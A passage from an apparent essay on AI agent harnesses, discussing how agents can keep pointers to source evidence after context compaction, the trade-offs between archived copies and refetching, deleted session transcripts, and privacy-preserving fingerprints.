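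People have the same problem. Greenberg's citation network shows how long scientists can go on citing papers without checking them, partly because checking takes effort. B and colleagues cite a study in which users took up to three times as long to verify cited information when systems wrote more freely instead of quoting sources. Better tools can reduce the effort. Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* presents a program that turns session files into readable web pages. According to *compaction in coding harnesses*, one harness sends the full list of changes to a file to a dashboard for the human reviewer, while the model sees one line.

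The harness could also open the source without waiting for the agent to ask. Claude Code already puts some material back after compaction, as *Post-Compaction File State Preservation* describes. A harness could do the same before any action that is hard to undo. When the agent tries to block the supplier's account, for example, the harness could fetch message 118 and show the email next to the request. This would add little work because few actions need it. The tests of Tether also suggest that software follows links more reliably than models do. Nobody seems to have measured whether showing the source this way would change what agents decide.

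### Changed pages, deleted records and privacy

An archived copy shows what the agent saw, while fetching the source again shows how things stand now. If a bookkeeper corrected the ledger at noon, the archived query from 10:14 still shows why the agent flagged three payments, but only a new query shows whether it should still flag them. Franke's archive keeps such copies, but CWL keeps none and so allows only a new fetch. A web address alone has the same limitation, because the page may have changed since the agent read it.

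An agent can mistake old copies for current facts. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes storing everything but choosing which evidence may influence the answer to each question. The system would then use an old employment record when the user asks about a previous job, but not when they ask who employs them now.

Many records don't last. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking examined, Claude Code's prompt history included 345 sessions, but 330 no longer had a transcript because Claude Code deletes old ones. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main transcript was gone but the subagents' files remained. A pointer stored in long-term memory could easily still be there after the message it points to has been deleted.

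Privacy is a much better reason than disk space to delete so much. About 2,970 files took up only 1.1 gigabytes, an average of less than 400 kilobytes each. But full records can contain passwords, source code and private documents, as Wong and Chen warn. When an agent "forgets" a result in Franke's system, the text disappears from the prompt but stays in the archive. *FSFM* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, argues that agents should actively forget sensitive data, which this kind of archive doesn't do.

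A harness can keep a pointer to the text without keeping a second copy. Guan published about 320,000 claims from news articles this way. The published files contain the position of each quotation but not its words, and a script fills in the words from the user's own copy of the articles. An agent's harness could record where the passage is in the email and leave the email in the mailbox, under the company's usual access rules. It could also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, as ExecWeave does for the content it stores. If someone later altered the email, the fingerprint would no longer match.

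If the company had to erase the whole email, the harness might still be allowed to keep a bare entry for message 118, recording that an unsigned email arrived on March 4 and that the company has since deleted it. An agent that followed the pointer would then learn that the kickback claim came from an anonymous sender, and would know to look for evidence elsewhere.
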